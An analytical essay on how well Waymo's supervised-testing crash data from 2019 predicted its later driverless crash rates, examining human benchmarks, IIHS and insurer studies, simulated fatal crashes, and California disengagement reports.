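Templeton (2020), who had once taken Waymo's safety driver training, gave the most enthusiastic reading of the data in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*. He calculated that Waymo's cars had one actual or simulated contact per 130,000 miles, slightly better than his estimate for human drivers when every minor touch counts. He estimated that over the full distance covered by the data, a good human driver would have 40 to 60 such events, including six injury crashes, while Waymo would have fewer than two modest injuries. He urged the company to expand at once in similar suburbs. When a reader asked about his shares in Waymo and Google, he replied that his holdings were his own business and too small to affect his opinion.

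The injury comparison is weaker than it looks. Templeton seems to have multiplied the 17 contacts in class S1 by a 10 percent chance of injury to get 1.7. But 10 percent is the minimum for that class, and Event H was close to the next class up, so 1.7 is a lower limit on the expected number of injuries.

Templeton's case also depended on fault, since Waymo's overall contact rate was close to his estimate for human drivers. Schwall and colleagues found an error or traffic violation by another road user in nearly every contact, including all eight in which an airbag deployed or would have deployed. Fault is relevant to who should pay for the damage and how Waymo might improve its software, but it does not reduce the number of collisions to expect while robotaxis share the road with human drivers.

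Legal fault also does not settle whether unusual driving by the robotaxi helped cause a collision. Residents had complained that Waymo's vans stopped too often and risked being rear-ended, according to Lee (2020), in *Waymo Issues Self-Driving Car Incident Score Card for Phoenix Area*. Schwall told reporters that the vans were not rear-ended more than the average human-driven vehicle in the area, but the paper has no rates to support this. Rear-end collisions make up 34 percent of both Waymo's list and police-reported crashes on similar roads. However, the robotaxi was in front in 15 of the 16 on Waymo's list, whereas human-driven vehicles are in front about half the time. Other drivers may have hit Waymo's cars unusually often, or Waymo's cars may have been better at avoiding hitting others.

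Schwall and colleagues concede that in the three contacts with a pedestrian or cyclist, the Waymo car had just stopped in a way the other person may not have expected.

The Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove* reports that safety drivers were better than the software at anticipating danger and preventing collisions in the 29 simulated events. This result follows from how Waymo selected the events. It included a takeover when the simulated replay came out worse than the real event. The list therefore cannot show how often the software would have avoided a crash that a human driver would not have.

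VentureBeat, a technology news site, was more critical, objecting that Waymo had left out earlier crashes in its Phoenix service and all its testing elsewhere, and that without outside vetting the company could underreport or misrepresent its results. Waymo (2020) reported that it had driven in ten states. Using only Phoenix data is reasonable for predicting driverless service in Phoenix. The lack of vetting is a more serious problem, because Waymo's models of human reactions are proprietary and outsiders could not rerun the 27 replays that make up most of the prediction.

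Comparing the results with human driving was difficult even for Waymo. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo researchers, describes a "credibility paradox". Robotaxis record even the lightest touch, so a company can measure its rate of minor contacts well, but about 60 percent of human drivers' property-damage crashes go unreported to the police. Human records are much better for severe crashes, but a test fleet has too few of these to measure a rate. The 2019 data are therefore most precise for minor contacts, for which the human benchmark is least reliable.

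Waymo also tracked incomplete trips and compliance with traffic rules, but *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* gives no figures for either. The published results therefore allow a prediction about collisions, but not about how often driverless cars would get stuck or break traffic laws.

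## Did Waymo's first million driverless miles match that prediction?

Waymo's cars passed one million driverless miles in January 2023. The next month, Trent Victor and colleagues at Waymo described all 20 contacts from those miles in *Safety Performance of the Waymo Rider-Only Automated Driving System at One Million Miles*. The 2019 record implied a rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles, so the expected number was seven or eight.

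Most of the contacts were slight. In eight, another vehicle backed into a stationary Waymo car, and six were front-to-rear collisions. Five involved objects in the road: a pylon, a shopping cart, a swinging gate, a folding sign and a miniature motorcycle. Nobody reported an injury. Two of the 20 were serious enough for the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a federal database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow. In the worse of the two, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), a driver looking at a phone while approaching a red light ran into the back of a Waymo car.

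The 2019 figures predicted severity better. They implied 1.1 contacts with an airbag deployment per million miles, and at that rate the chance of two or more in a million miles is about 30 percent. The comparison is rough, because a car can need towing without its airbags deploying.

The absence of injuries is weak evidence either way. If each predicted S1 contact had only a 10 percent chance of causing an injury, the minimum for that class, a million miles would pass without an injury 77 percent of the time. Waymo presented the results as further evidence that its system reduces injuries and deaths, but human drivers would also complete a million miles without an injury crash about 14 percent of the time at the benchmark Waymo uses for Phoenix, 1.95 injury crashes per million miles.

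### Comparing the two lists

The one driverless crash that Schwall and colleagues listed, from September 2020, is probably in the newer list as well. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, gives Waymo's driverless mileage by city and year, and its figures for 2020 through 2022 total about 926,000 miles. The newer count reached a million in January 2023, so it almost certainly started with the earliest driverless trips.

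With that crash, the earlier list has 47 contacts, or 7.7 per million miles. The table leaves it out and uses the other 46.

| Type of contact | Supervised testing in 2019 | Expected in a million driverless miles | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Angled | 15 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 2 | 0.3 | 8 |
| Object in the road | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All other types | 14 | 2.3 | 1 |
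| Total | 46 | 7.5 | 20 |

The observed contact rate was 2.7 times the predicted rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.6 to 4.5 that accounts only for chance. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, the probability of 20 or more of the 66 contacts falling in the million driverless miles would be about 1 in 1,800, so chance is a poor explanation for the total. Including simulated contacts did bring the prediction closer, since the 19 real contacts in supervised testing would have implied only 3.1 per million miles.

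All the excess comes from reversing vehicles and objects in the road. Without those two types, the 2019 record implies 7.2 contacts per million miles, and the driverless cars had seven. That agreement is partly luck, because there were more rear-end collisions than expected and fewer angled ones.

The rise in reversing contacts is the larger anomaly. If the rates had not changed, the chance that at least eight of the ten reversing contacts would happen in the million driverless miles is about 1 in 190,000, compared with about 1 in 18,000 for all five object contacts.

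Both calculations exaggerate the surprise, because these types were singled out after the data were in, and a search for the oddest row in a table will always find one. Multiplying the chance for objects by ten, as a rough allowance for ten rows that might have stood out, still gives 1 in 1,800. One of the five is also little evidence about driving, since the wind blew the folding sign into the car. Excluding it leaves four out of four, which would have a chance of about 1 in 2,500 before any such allowance.

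The missing angled collisions are much less surprising. At the 2019 rate, the chance of driving a million miles without one is between 8 and 9 percent, or 10 percent after also allowing for chance in the 2019 count. Four of the 15 were right-turn conflicts that Waymo's engineers had found in the replays and could work on. If they fixed all four, the chance of no angled collisions rises to 16 percent. By the rule of three, a million miles without an angled collision is compatible with any rate up to 3 per million, which is above the predicted 2.5.

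Waymo says none of the 20 contacts happened at an intersection. Waymo must mean inside the junction, because its most serious crash involved a driver approaching a red light.

### Why were there more contacts?

Between 2019 and 2023, Waymo removed the safety driver, but it also expanded to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, introduced a new vehicle, and updated its software.

San Francisco can't account for the increase by itself. Waymo drove only about 70,000 driverless miles there in 2022, according to figures in Teoh and colleagues. Even if every mile between the end of that year and the millionth was also in San Francisco, the city's share would be about 14 percent. If the rest of the fleet had kept to the 2019 rate, the San Francisco cars would have needed about 94 contacts per million miles, more than 12 times that rate, to account for the increase. Through 2024, Waymo's driverless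 cars had 1.56 crashes per million miles in San Francisco that were arguably serious enough to report to the police, compared with 1.10 in Phoenix. Rates of minor contacts may differ more between the cities, but probably not twelvefold. Downtown Phoenix is harder to rule out because the mileage figures do not separate it from the suburbs.

More frequent passenger stops would explain the contacts with reversing vehicles well. In one of the eight contacts, a car backed out of a parking space into a Waymo car that was waiting for its rider. By early 2020, Waymo was giving between 900 and 1,900 supervised rides a week, and if that was also typical of 2019, its test cars drove roughly 60 to 130 miles for each ride. A city taxi trip is usually a few miles long, so cars used mainly as taxis would have spent far more time per mile stopped at curbs and in parking lots, where people reverse. Testing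 this would require knowing the number of pickups and drop-offs in each period.

A safety driver might also have prevented some of these contacts without taking over from the automated system, for example by sounding the horn at someone backing toward the stationary car. There would then be no takeover to replay.

Both lists include contacts too light to cause damage, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car in the 2019 definition. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that Waymo began counting trivial contacts only after 2019. But Schwall and colleagues describe their data as coming from public roads, and they note that reversing collisions usually happen in parking lots or on slow local streets. If they left out parking lots and Victor and colleagues did not, part of the increase in both reversing and object contacts would come from that difference in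 coverage.

At least one driverless contact in this period happened in a parking lot. In December 2022, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-4363* (2022), a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix slowed for a barrier arm, then drove on at 11 miles per hour and pushed it open. The car was damaged and needed a tow. This is probably the "swinging gate" in Waymo's list, though the list and the federal report share no identifier to confirm it.

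The car in Phoenix was a Jaguar I-Pace, whereas all the 2019 miles were in Chrysler Pacifica minivans. A new vehicle with new software might handle gates and debris worse than the old one, even if it drives better overall. *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the document that opened NHTSA's investigation of Waymo's fifth-generation system, lists 22 incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. In some of them, a test driver was on board and the system disengaged moments before the incident. These cases are some evidence that the absence of a safety driver was not essential to such incidents.

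Supervised testing of the newer system could therefore have exposed at least some of these errors. The right comparison for the million driverless miles would be supervised miles in the same car, with the same software and in the same places. But Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, as Teoh and colleagues point out, so outsiders can read the supervised crash reports but cannot calculate crash rates from them. The public data are not enough to distinguish a worse response to objects from a change in where the cars drove.

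### Could takeovers have hidden the object strikes?

If the supervised cars of 2019 also met objects that would have caused five contacts per million miles, they would have had about 30 contacts over 6.1 million miles without intervention. Safety drivers would have had to prevent at least 90 percent of those to have even a 5 percent chance of recording none. This is believable for a cart or a pylon that a person can see from a distance. In the 2019 record, safety drivers prevented or softened 14 of the 15 angled collisions, which usually give less warning.

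The replays should then have produced about 30 simulated contacts with objects, but they produced none. Takeovers can explain the gap only if the simulator did not check for loose objects, and Waymo's published method does not make clear whether it did. If it did, the better explanation is the newer car, the newer places or a difference in what Waymo counted.

Later crash reports give the takeover explanation some indirect support. Teoh and colleagues read the federal reports on crashes of several companies' automated cars from July 2021 through December 2024. They kept the crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, along with the doubtful cases. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 1 of the 41 crashes in which it had a driver inside, and in 11 of the 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars. Safety drivers who brake or steer in time would produce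 this difference, but differences between companies and cities might also produce it.

### Do minor contacts foretell severe crashes?

Victor and colleagues argue that a count of minor contacts does not necessarily predict severe crashes, because the two tend to come from different situations. A typical minor contact is a driver backing into a parked car at walking pace. Most deaths on urban roads come from crossing traffic, head-on crashes, collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that leave the road. A fleet could therefore have twice as many minor contacts as another and still be less likely to kill anyone.

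Schwall and colleagues had taken a slightly different view in 2020, writing that minor contacts may help analysts assess the risk of severe crashes if the geometry of each contact is considered. A light touch between two cars crossing at a junction would then deserve more attention than a dented door in a parking lot.

In the crash reports that Teoh and colleagues classified, only 7 percent of backing crashes were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 20 percent of front-to-rear crashes and 72 percent of T-bone crashes, in which the front of one car hits the side of another. Percentages like these allow a test, because applying them to the 20 driverless contacts gives a rough forecast of how many would be reportable.

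| Type of contact | Share serious enough to report | Driverless contacts | Implied reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle reversing | 7% | 8 | 0.6 |
| Front-to-rear | 20% | 6 | 1.2 |
| Object in the road | 0 to 22% | 5 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Other | 22% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 20 | 2.0 to 3.1 |

The range for objects is wide because Teoh and colleagues had data on only nine crashes with fixed objects and did not count running over small debris as a crash. For the one remaining contact, the table uses their average for all types.

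The same method applied to the 46 contacts from 2019 gives about 13 reportable crashes, nearly eight of them angled. That is 2.2 per million miles. The driverless cars had 2.7 times as many contacts per mile, but their implied rate of reportable crashes was between 10 percent lower and 40 percent higher. In fact there were two, by Waymo's count of the crashes that met the federal criteria. So the 20 events support the argument of Victor and colleagues, at least for the difference between a dent and a police report. (The test is not fully independent, since some of the 20 contacts are among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues classified.)

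Drawing conclusions about deaths from these contacts is much harder. Waymo points out that none of the 20 contacts belonged to the crash types that account for 94 percent of fatal collisions. The breakdown in Schwall and colleagues gives the same percentage for all types except rear-end, sideswipe and reversing crashes. Those three types make up 46 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes on comparable roads, so two such crashes involving human drivers would have about a 21 percent chance of both avoiding the deadlier types. The other 18 contacts add little evidence because human crash records leave out most events that light.

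Waymo's statement also depends on how it classifies objects. Crashes into fixed objects are among the deadlier types, and the federal report on the barrier arm lists the object as "Other Fixed Object". Taken literally, that code makes the crash an exception to Waymo's statement. Waymo's classification is still sensible, because pushing open a parking barrier has little in common with hitting a tree at speed.

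Minor and severe crashes can also have the same geometry. In January 2025, a driverless Waymo car and a car behind it were stopped at a red light in San Francisco when an SUV ran into them at high speed. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that one person died in the six-car pileup and five others were injured. Most of the rear-end collisions in the 2019 list were low-speed versions of the same crash. Those collisions showed that other drivers would hit Waymo's cars from behind, but not how fast the worst of those drivers would be going.

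Whether the robotaxi was moving at contact matters more for judging its software. In more than half of the 20 contacts, a human driver hit a stationary Waymo car, so those contacts mainly show where the car had stopped. A moving car that hits an object has failed to detect it, misjudged it or braked too late, and the harm depends on the object and the speed. In November 2024, a Waymo car in Chandler, Arizona, braked for an empty shopping cart in its lane but still hit it. The crash report to NHTSA (2024) gives the car's speed as 42 miles per hour.

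In the collision with the barrier arm, the software apparently reacted to the obstacle, but the car kept going. NHTSA included that crash in its 2024 investigation, and Waymo later recalled its software over collisions with gates and chains.

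## What have later driverless miles shown about crashes?

By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Over that distance they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than Waymo would expect of human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. According to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company released the figures in September 2026 and for the first time translated them into crashes avoided, including 841 injury crashes.

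| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 182 | 1,023 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 | 437 |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | 13 | 288 |

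The last two columns follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. In about five out of six of Waymo's airbag crashes, only other vehicles' airbags deployed, compared with about a third for human drivers. One would expect this if other drivers often run into the back of Waymo's cars, because a rear-end crash is more likely to set off the striking car's airbags than the struck car's.

Earlier studies by Waymo's researchers had already found a large reduction. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.1 million miles, against a human benchmark of 2.80. By 56.7 million miles, the same group had enough crashes to compare individual types. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found no type that was significantly more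 common for Waymo than for human drivers.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo knows how often its own cars crash, but Understanding AI points out that it is harder to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed in their place.

Waymo starts with the local rate of police-reported crashes away from freeways and adjusts it in two ways.

The adjustment for location matters because human crash rates are higher in dense districts, where robotaxis do much of their driving. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. For example, if human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown would be compared with a human rate of 5.

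Waymo divides the police-reported injury crash rate by 0.68 to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. This raises the human benchmark from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without this correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would be 74 percent below the human rate instead of 82 percent.

Waymo also trims its crash list to match police records, removing crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was parked in a proper space. If a robotaxi brakes and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo does not count the crash, though police data would also leave out a human driver in the same position.

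Waymo requests the police report to classify a serious injury, and marks the case as unknown until the report arrives. Only three cases are confirmed, so a few late reports could double the rate, but six crashes would still be 90 percent fewer than the 58 expected.

### Which crashes became rarer

At human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They had 15, which is 96 percent fewer. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes. Waymo's cars had 88, which is 48 percent fewer than the expected 169. These crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

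A car that never ran into the vehicle ahead, but was still hit from behind at the usual rate, would have about half as many rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues counted these two kinds of crash separately, using crashes through 2024 that were arguably serious enough to report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, with a 95 percent range from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more. Still, it does not support the complaint from Phoenix residents that Waymo's cars make rear-end collisions more likely by stopping too often.

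The supervised record of 2019 had implied a different mix. Airbag crashes allow the fairest comparison, because both records include them.

| Type of airbag crash | 2019 count, with prevented contacts added | Predicted rate per million miles | Driverless count through June 2026 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1 | 0.16 | 34 | 0.13 |
| Angled or at an intersection | 5 | 0.82 | 12 | 0.04 |
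| Head-on | 1 | 0.16 | 9 | 0.03 |
| All other types | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.09 |
| Total | 7 | 1.1 | 80 | 0.29 |

The predicted total was almost four times too high, and the observed rate is below 0.5, the lower end of the prediction's 95 percent range. The rate in Phoenix alone is 0.30, so the newer cities do not explain the difference. Most of the error is in angled crashes. The forecast had five angled crashes for every rear-end crash, but the driverless cars had nearly three rear-end crashes for every intersection crash.

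Four of the five angled crashes in the 2019 count come from simulated replays of takeovers. Including them in a forecast assumes the software stays as it was in 2019. Waymo used those takeovers to improve the software, and later versions probably avoid many such crashes unaided. The simulations may also have predicted too many crashes. Public data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

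The forecast was much more accurate for rear-end crashes, which software can do less to prevent, though one crash in 2019 is weak evidence for any rate. It did not predict secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision and account for 19 of the 80 airbag crashes.

### The forecast from fatal crashes

Waymo also made a forecast that did not depend on its test miles. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed fatal crashes near Phoenix and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of the human drivers.

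The researchers began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and obtained usable records for 92. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the vehicles' movements without knowing that Waymo would use the results or why. The researchers did not use the software to replace motorcyclists, truck drivers or drivers towing trailers. They also excluded roads with limits above 45 miles per hour and places where Waymo had no suitable map. That left 72 crashes. They replaced one driver at a time with the software, and at most two per crash, which gave 91 simulations.

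In 52 of the simulations, the software replaced the initiator, the person who made the first unexpected move. In the other 39, it replaced the responder, who had to react. The software began driving well before the conflict, and the researchers timed its approach so the vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. The other driver never braked or swerved, which generally made the test harder. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

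In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes without hard braking or swerving. It stayed in its lane, stopped at red lights and waited for a gap before turning. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and reduced the severity of four more. In all four, another vehicle turned left across its path, much as in Event H from the 2019 record. The benefit varied widely. In one case, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11 to 0.7 percent. In another, the risk fell only from 48 to 37 percent.

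In the other three simulations, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, as had happened in the real crashes. The Waymo car was waiting at a red light in one, pulling away on green in another, and driving at a steady speed in the third.

| Type of crash | Simulations in 2021 | Crashes avoided | Later difference in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 57 | 53 (93%) | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 | 16 (100%) | −93% |
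| Single vehicle | 6 | 6 (100%) | −97% |
| Front-to-rear | 5 | 2 (40%) | −48% |
| Cyclist | 4 | 4 (100%) | −86% |
| Head-on | 3 | 3 (100%) | Not listed |
| All | 91 | 84 (92%) | −82% |

The later record supports the main contrast between intersection and rear-end crashes. The 40 and 48 percent figures are close partly by luck, since there were only five front-to-rear simulations. The totals differ partly because rear-end crashes were 5 percent of the simulations but 17 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. If the simulated results for each type held for the mix of crashes expected from human drivers, and Waymo avoided every crash of the types that were not simulated, the total reduction would be about 87 percent.

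Head-on crashes match the simulation less closely. The software avoided all three in simulation, but Waymo's driverless cars have had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, against 13 expected. That difference could be due to chance. A car can often do little when someone drives straight at it.

The two results also measure different things. A simulation of human crashes shows whether the software would have avoided them, but leaves out crashes that only a robotaxi would cause. The driverless record reflects both effects. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated system may fail in ways that people do not, and that other drivers may misread what it is about to do. Their simulations also assumed typical sensor performance and mostly left out surrounding traffic, and the roads were dry in every crash. These conditions could have made the software look better than it was.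 Fatal crashes in one suburb are also a narrow basis for forecasting injuries of any severity in five metropolitan areas.

### What other researchers found

Every estimate of Waymo's driverless crash rate depends on mileage that the company supplies, but outside researchers have tested the rest of the comparison.

Teoh and colleagues counted only reportable crashes, so they did not need Waymo's correction for unreported ones. In 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower than theirs, based on 14 crashes. In another seven crashes, nobody had recorded whether anyone was injured. If all seven caused injuries, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 72 percent lower.

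Some of the study's results were too imprecise to use. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 percent above that of human drivers, but the 95 percent range ran from 62 percent below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's newer data are much clearer, with nine cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He adds that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

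*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses a method that needs no mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types in federal reports from all robotaxi companies with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Waymo accounts for 79 percent of the driverless crashes in the comparison. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share.

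In rear-end crashes that caused an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang took the rear-end roles from coded fields in the federal reports. For crash types, Jang used a language model to classify the companies' narratives. It agreed with the coded fields only 74 percent of the time, so the result for turning crashes is less certain. Because the mix of crashes doesn't show how many there were in total, Jang's work supports the pattern in Waymo's data but not the 82 percent figure.

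Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the same study found reductions of 86 and 90 percent when compared with newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

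Liability claims depend on who was responsible. A driver who runs into a stopped robotaxi will usually face the claim, so claims should fall more than crashes. Waymo also took part in the work, so it is not independent. NAMIC, a trade association of US mutual insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

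### Objections to the benchmark

The size of the reduction depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with, especially in San Francisco. The table gives injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS rates cover 2021 to 2024, or the part of that period when Waymo operated in the city.

| City | Waymo's cars | Waymo's human benchmark | The same before correction for unreported crashes | Human rate in the IIHS study |
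|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |

Before the correction, the two human crash rates are nearly identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human rate is 3.6 times as high. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the places where its cars drive most. Waymo's method better suits cars that drive mainly in a dense city. But it also means that San Francisco, with 30 percent of Waymo's miles, accounts for 54 percent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers.

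A much harsher test uses the IIHS rates for all four cities, weighted by Waymo's current mileage, with no allowance for unreported crashes. The benchmark then falls to 1.42, and Waymo's injury rate would still be about 53 percent below it.

Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so fewer people can be hurt in them. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable driverless crashes involved an empty car. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent.

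Empty cars probably account for some of the reduction in injuries, but not most of it. In that part of Jang's study, someone was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes, but in 44 percent of those with a passenger on board. If all of Waymo's cars had been occupied and its injury rate had risen in the same proportion, the rate would have been about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the benchmark.

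The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and speeding drivers, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it has no benchmark for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive, and it gives a similar reason for not comparing its cars with taxi drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a robotaxi service "safe".

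Weighting by location may not fully account for the choice of road. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars favor slow streets, part of the reduction in serious injuries comes from their routes. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo, because the benchmark doesn't adjust for it and crash rates are generally higher late at night. In the study, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by speed limit and hour, no one can calculate the net effect.

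A lower crash rate per mile could still mean more crashes if robotaxis add enough traffic. The result depends on what the robotaxi trips replace, so it is hard to justify Waymo's argument that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent. At Waymo's current injury rate, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But a trip that replaces a train ride, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds some risk at any crash rate above zero.

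### What the comparison cannot show

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The human drivers in the IIHS study had 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo has had three confirmed crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any case still marked unknown. But a fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes by chance about 15 percent of the time.

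The benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo still has limited freeway mileage, so the results provide little evidence about driving at high speed. They also count only collisions, so they omit incidents in which a robotaxi passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything, even though the miles driven are included.

The results also don't compare driverless cars with supervised ones. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) comes closest to doing so. It calculated crash rates in San Francisco for human ride-hailing drivers, supervised test cars and driverless cars, and found that the supervised cars crashed about as often as the human drivers. But the supervised cars' rate leaves out the crashes that safety drivers prevented, and the study had only about a million driverless Waymo miles for comparison.

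Teoh and colleagues identified 89 reportable Waymo crashes through 2024, 25 of which happened during supervised driving. Those 25 crashes do not give a crash rate without Waymo's supervised mileage.

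## Did other companies' test records predict their driverless records?

For companies other than Waymo, the main public record of supervised testing was California's annual disengagement reports. Before Cruise lost its driverless permits, it reported far fewer disengagements per mile than Waymo. Its test cars drove 863,111 miles with nine disengagements in the year to November 2022, or one every 95,901 miles, according to *Want to see how fast autonomous vehicle ASICs have improved*, a summary of the state data by the chip design company EnSilica. Waymo had one every 17,060 miles.

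Chance does not explain the gap, even though Cruise had only nine disengagements. The 95 percent range for Cruise is about 50,500 to 210,000 miles per disengagement, and even the lower end is three times Waymo's figure.

The driverless records reversed the ranking by disengagement rate. Cruise's driverless service ended after the dragging crash of October 2023, while Waymo's continued with far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. In San Francisco in 2022 and 2023, Cruise's driverless cars had at least two and a half times as many crashes per mile as Waymo's. Disengagement rates were therefore misleading for these two companies, but two companies can be ranked in only two ways, so a single reversal does not prove that the rates always mislead.

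The table gives miles per disengagement. The earliest figures come from *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the 2020 figures from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), and the 2023 figures from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024).

| Company | December 2017 to November 2019 | Year to November 2020 | Year to November 2022 | Year to November 2023 |
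|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | About 10,000 | 28,520 | 95,901 | No disengagements |
| Waymo | About 10,000 | 29,945 | 17,060 | 17,311 |
| Zoox | About 1,700 | – | 26,292 | 177,602 |

Cruise and Waymo reported nearly the same disengagement rates in testing until 2020. Cruise's rate then fell well below Waymo's, and Cruise reported no disengagements for the year of the crash that ended its service.

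### Why the ranking misled

Part of the explanation is that companies decided which disengagements to count. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, that each company had its own definition of a reportable disengagement. Waymo simulated what would have happened without the takeover and left out cases where nothing bad happened in the simulation. Eight of the nine disengagements Cruise reported for 2022 were to prevent a crash caused by another driver, and the ninth was a precaution over lane keeping. Cruise was probably counting narrowly, because it is hard to believe that its safety drivers took over as a precaution only once in 863,111 miles of city testing.

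Waymo's disengagement rate depends heavily on what counts as a disengagement. Its Phoenix data for 2019 imply more than 27,000 disengagements of every kind in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles. When EnSilica looked at the California figures that year, Waymo averaged 11,018 miles between disengagements under the state's definition. San Francisco Bay Area streets are no easier than suburban Phoenix, so nearly all of that fiftyfold difference must come from how disengagements were counted.

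Apple, which never opened a robotaxi service, was at the other extreme. It filed roughly 6,000 of the 8,216 disengagement reports for 2022, or about 73 percent, while Cruise filed nine. Khan and colleagues note that many safety drivers had instructions to take over whenever they had any doubt. A company with that policy will look worse than one that tells its drivers to wait, even if their software is identical.

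The written explanations don't help much either. The 8,216 reports contained only 238 distinct descriptions, because companies reused the same phrases. Planning errors were the most common cause in 2022 and prediction errors in 2023, but companies entered and left the program between those years, and those that stayed changed how they described events.

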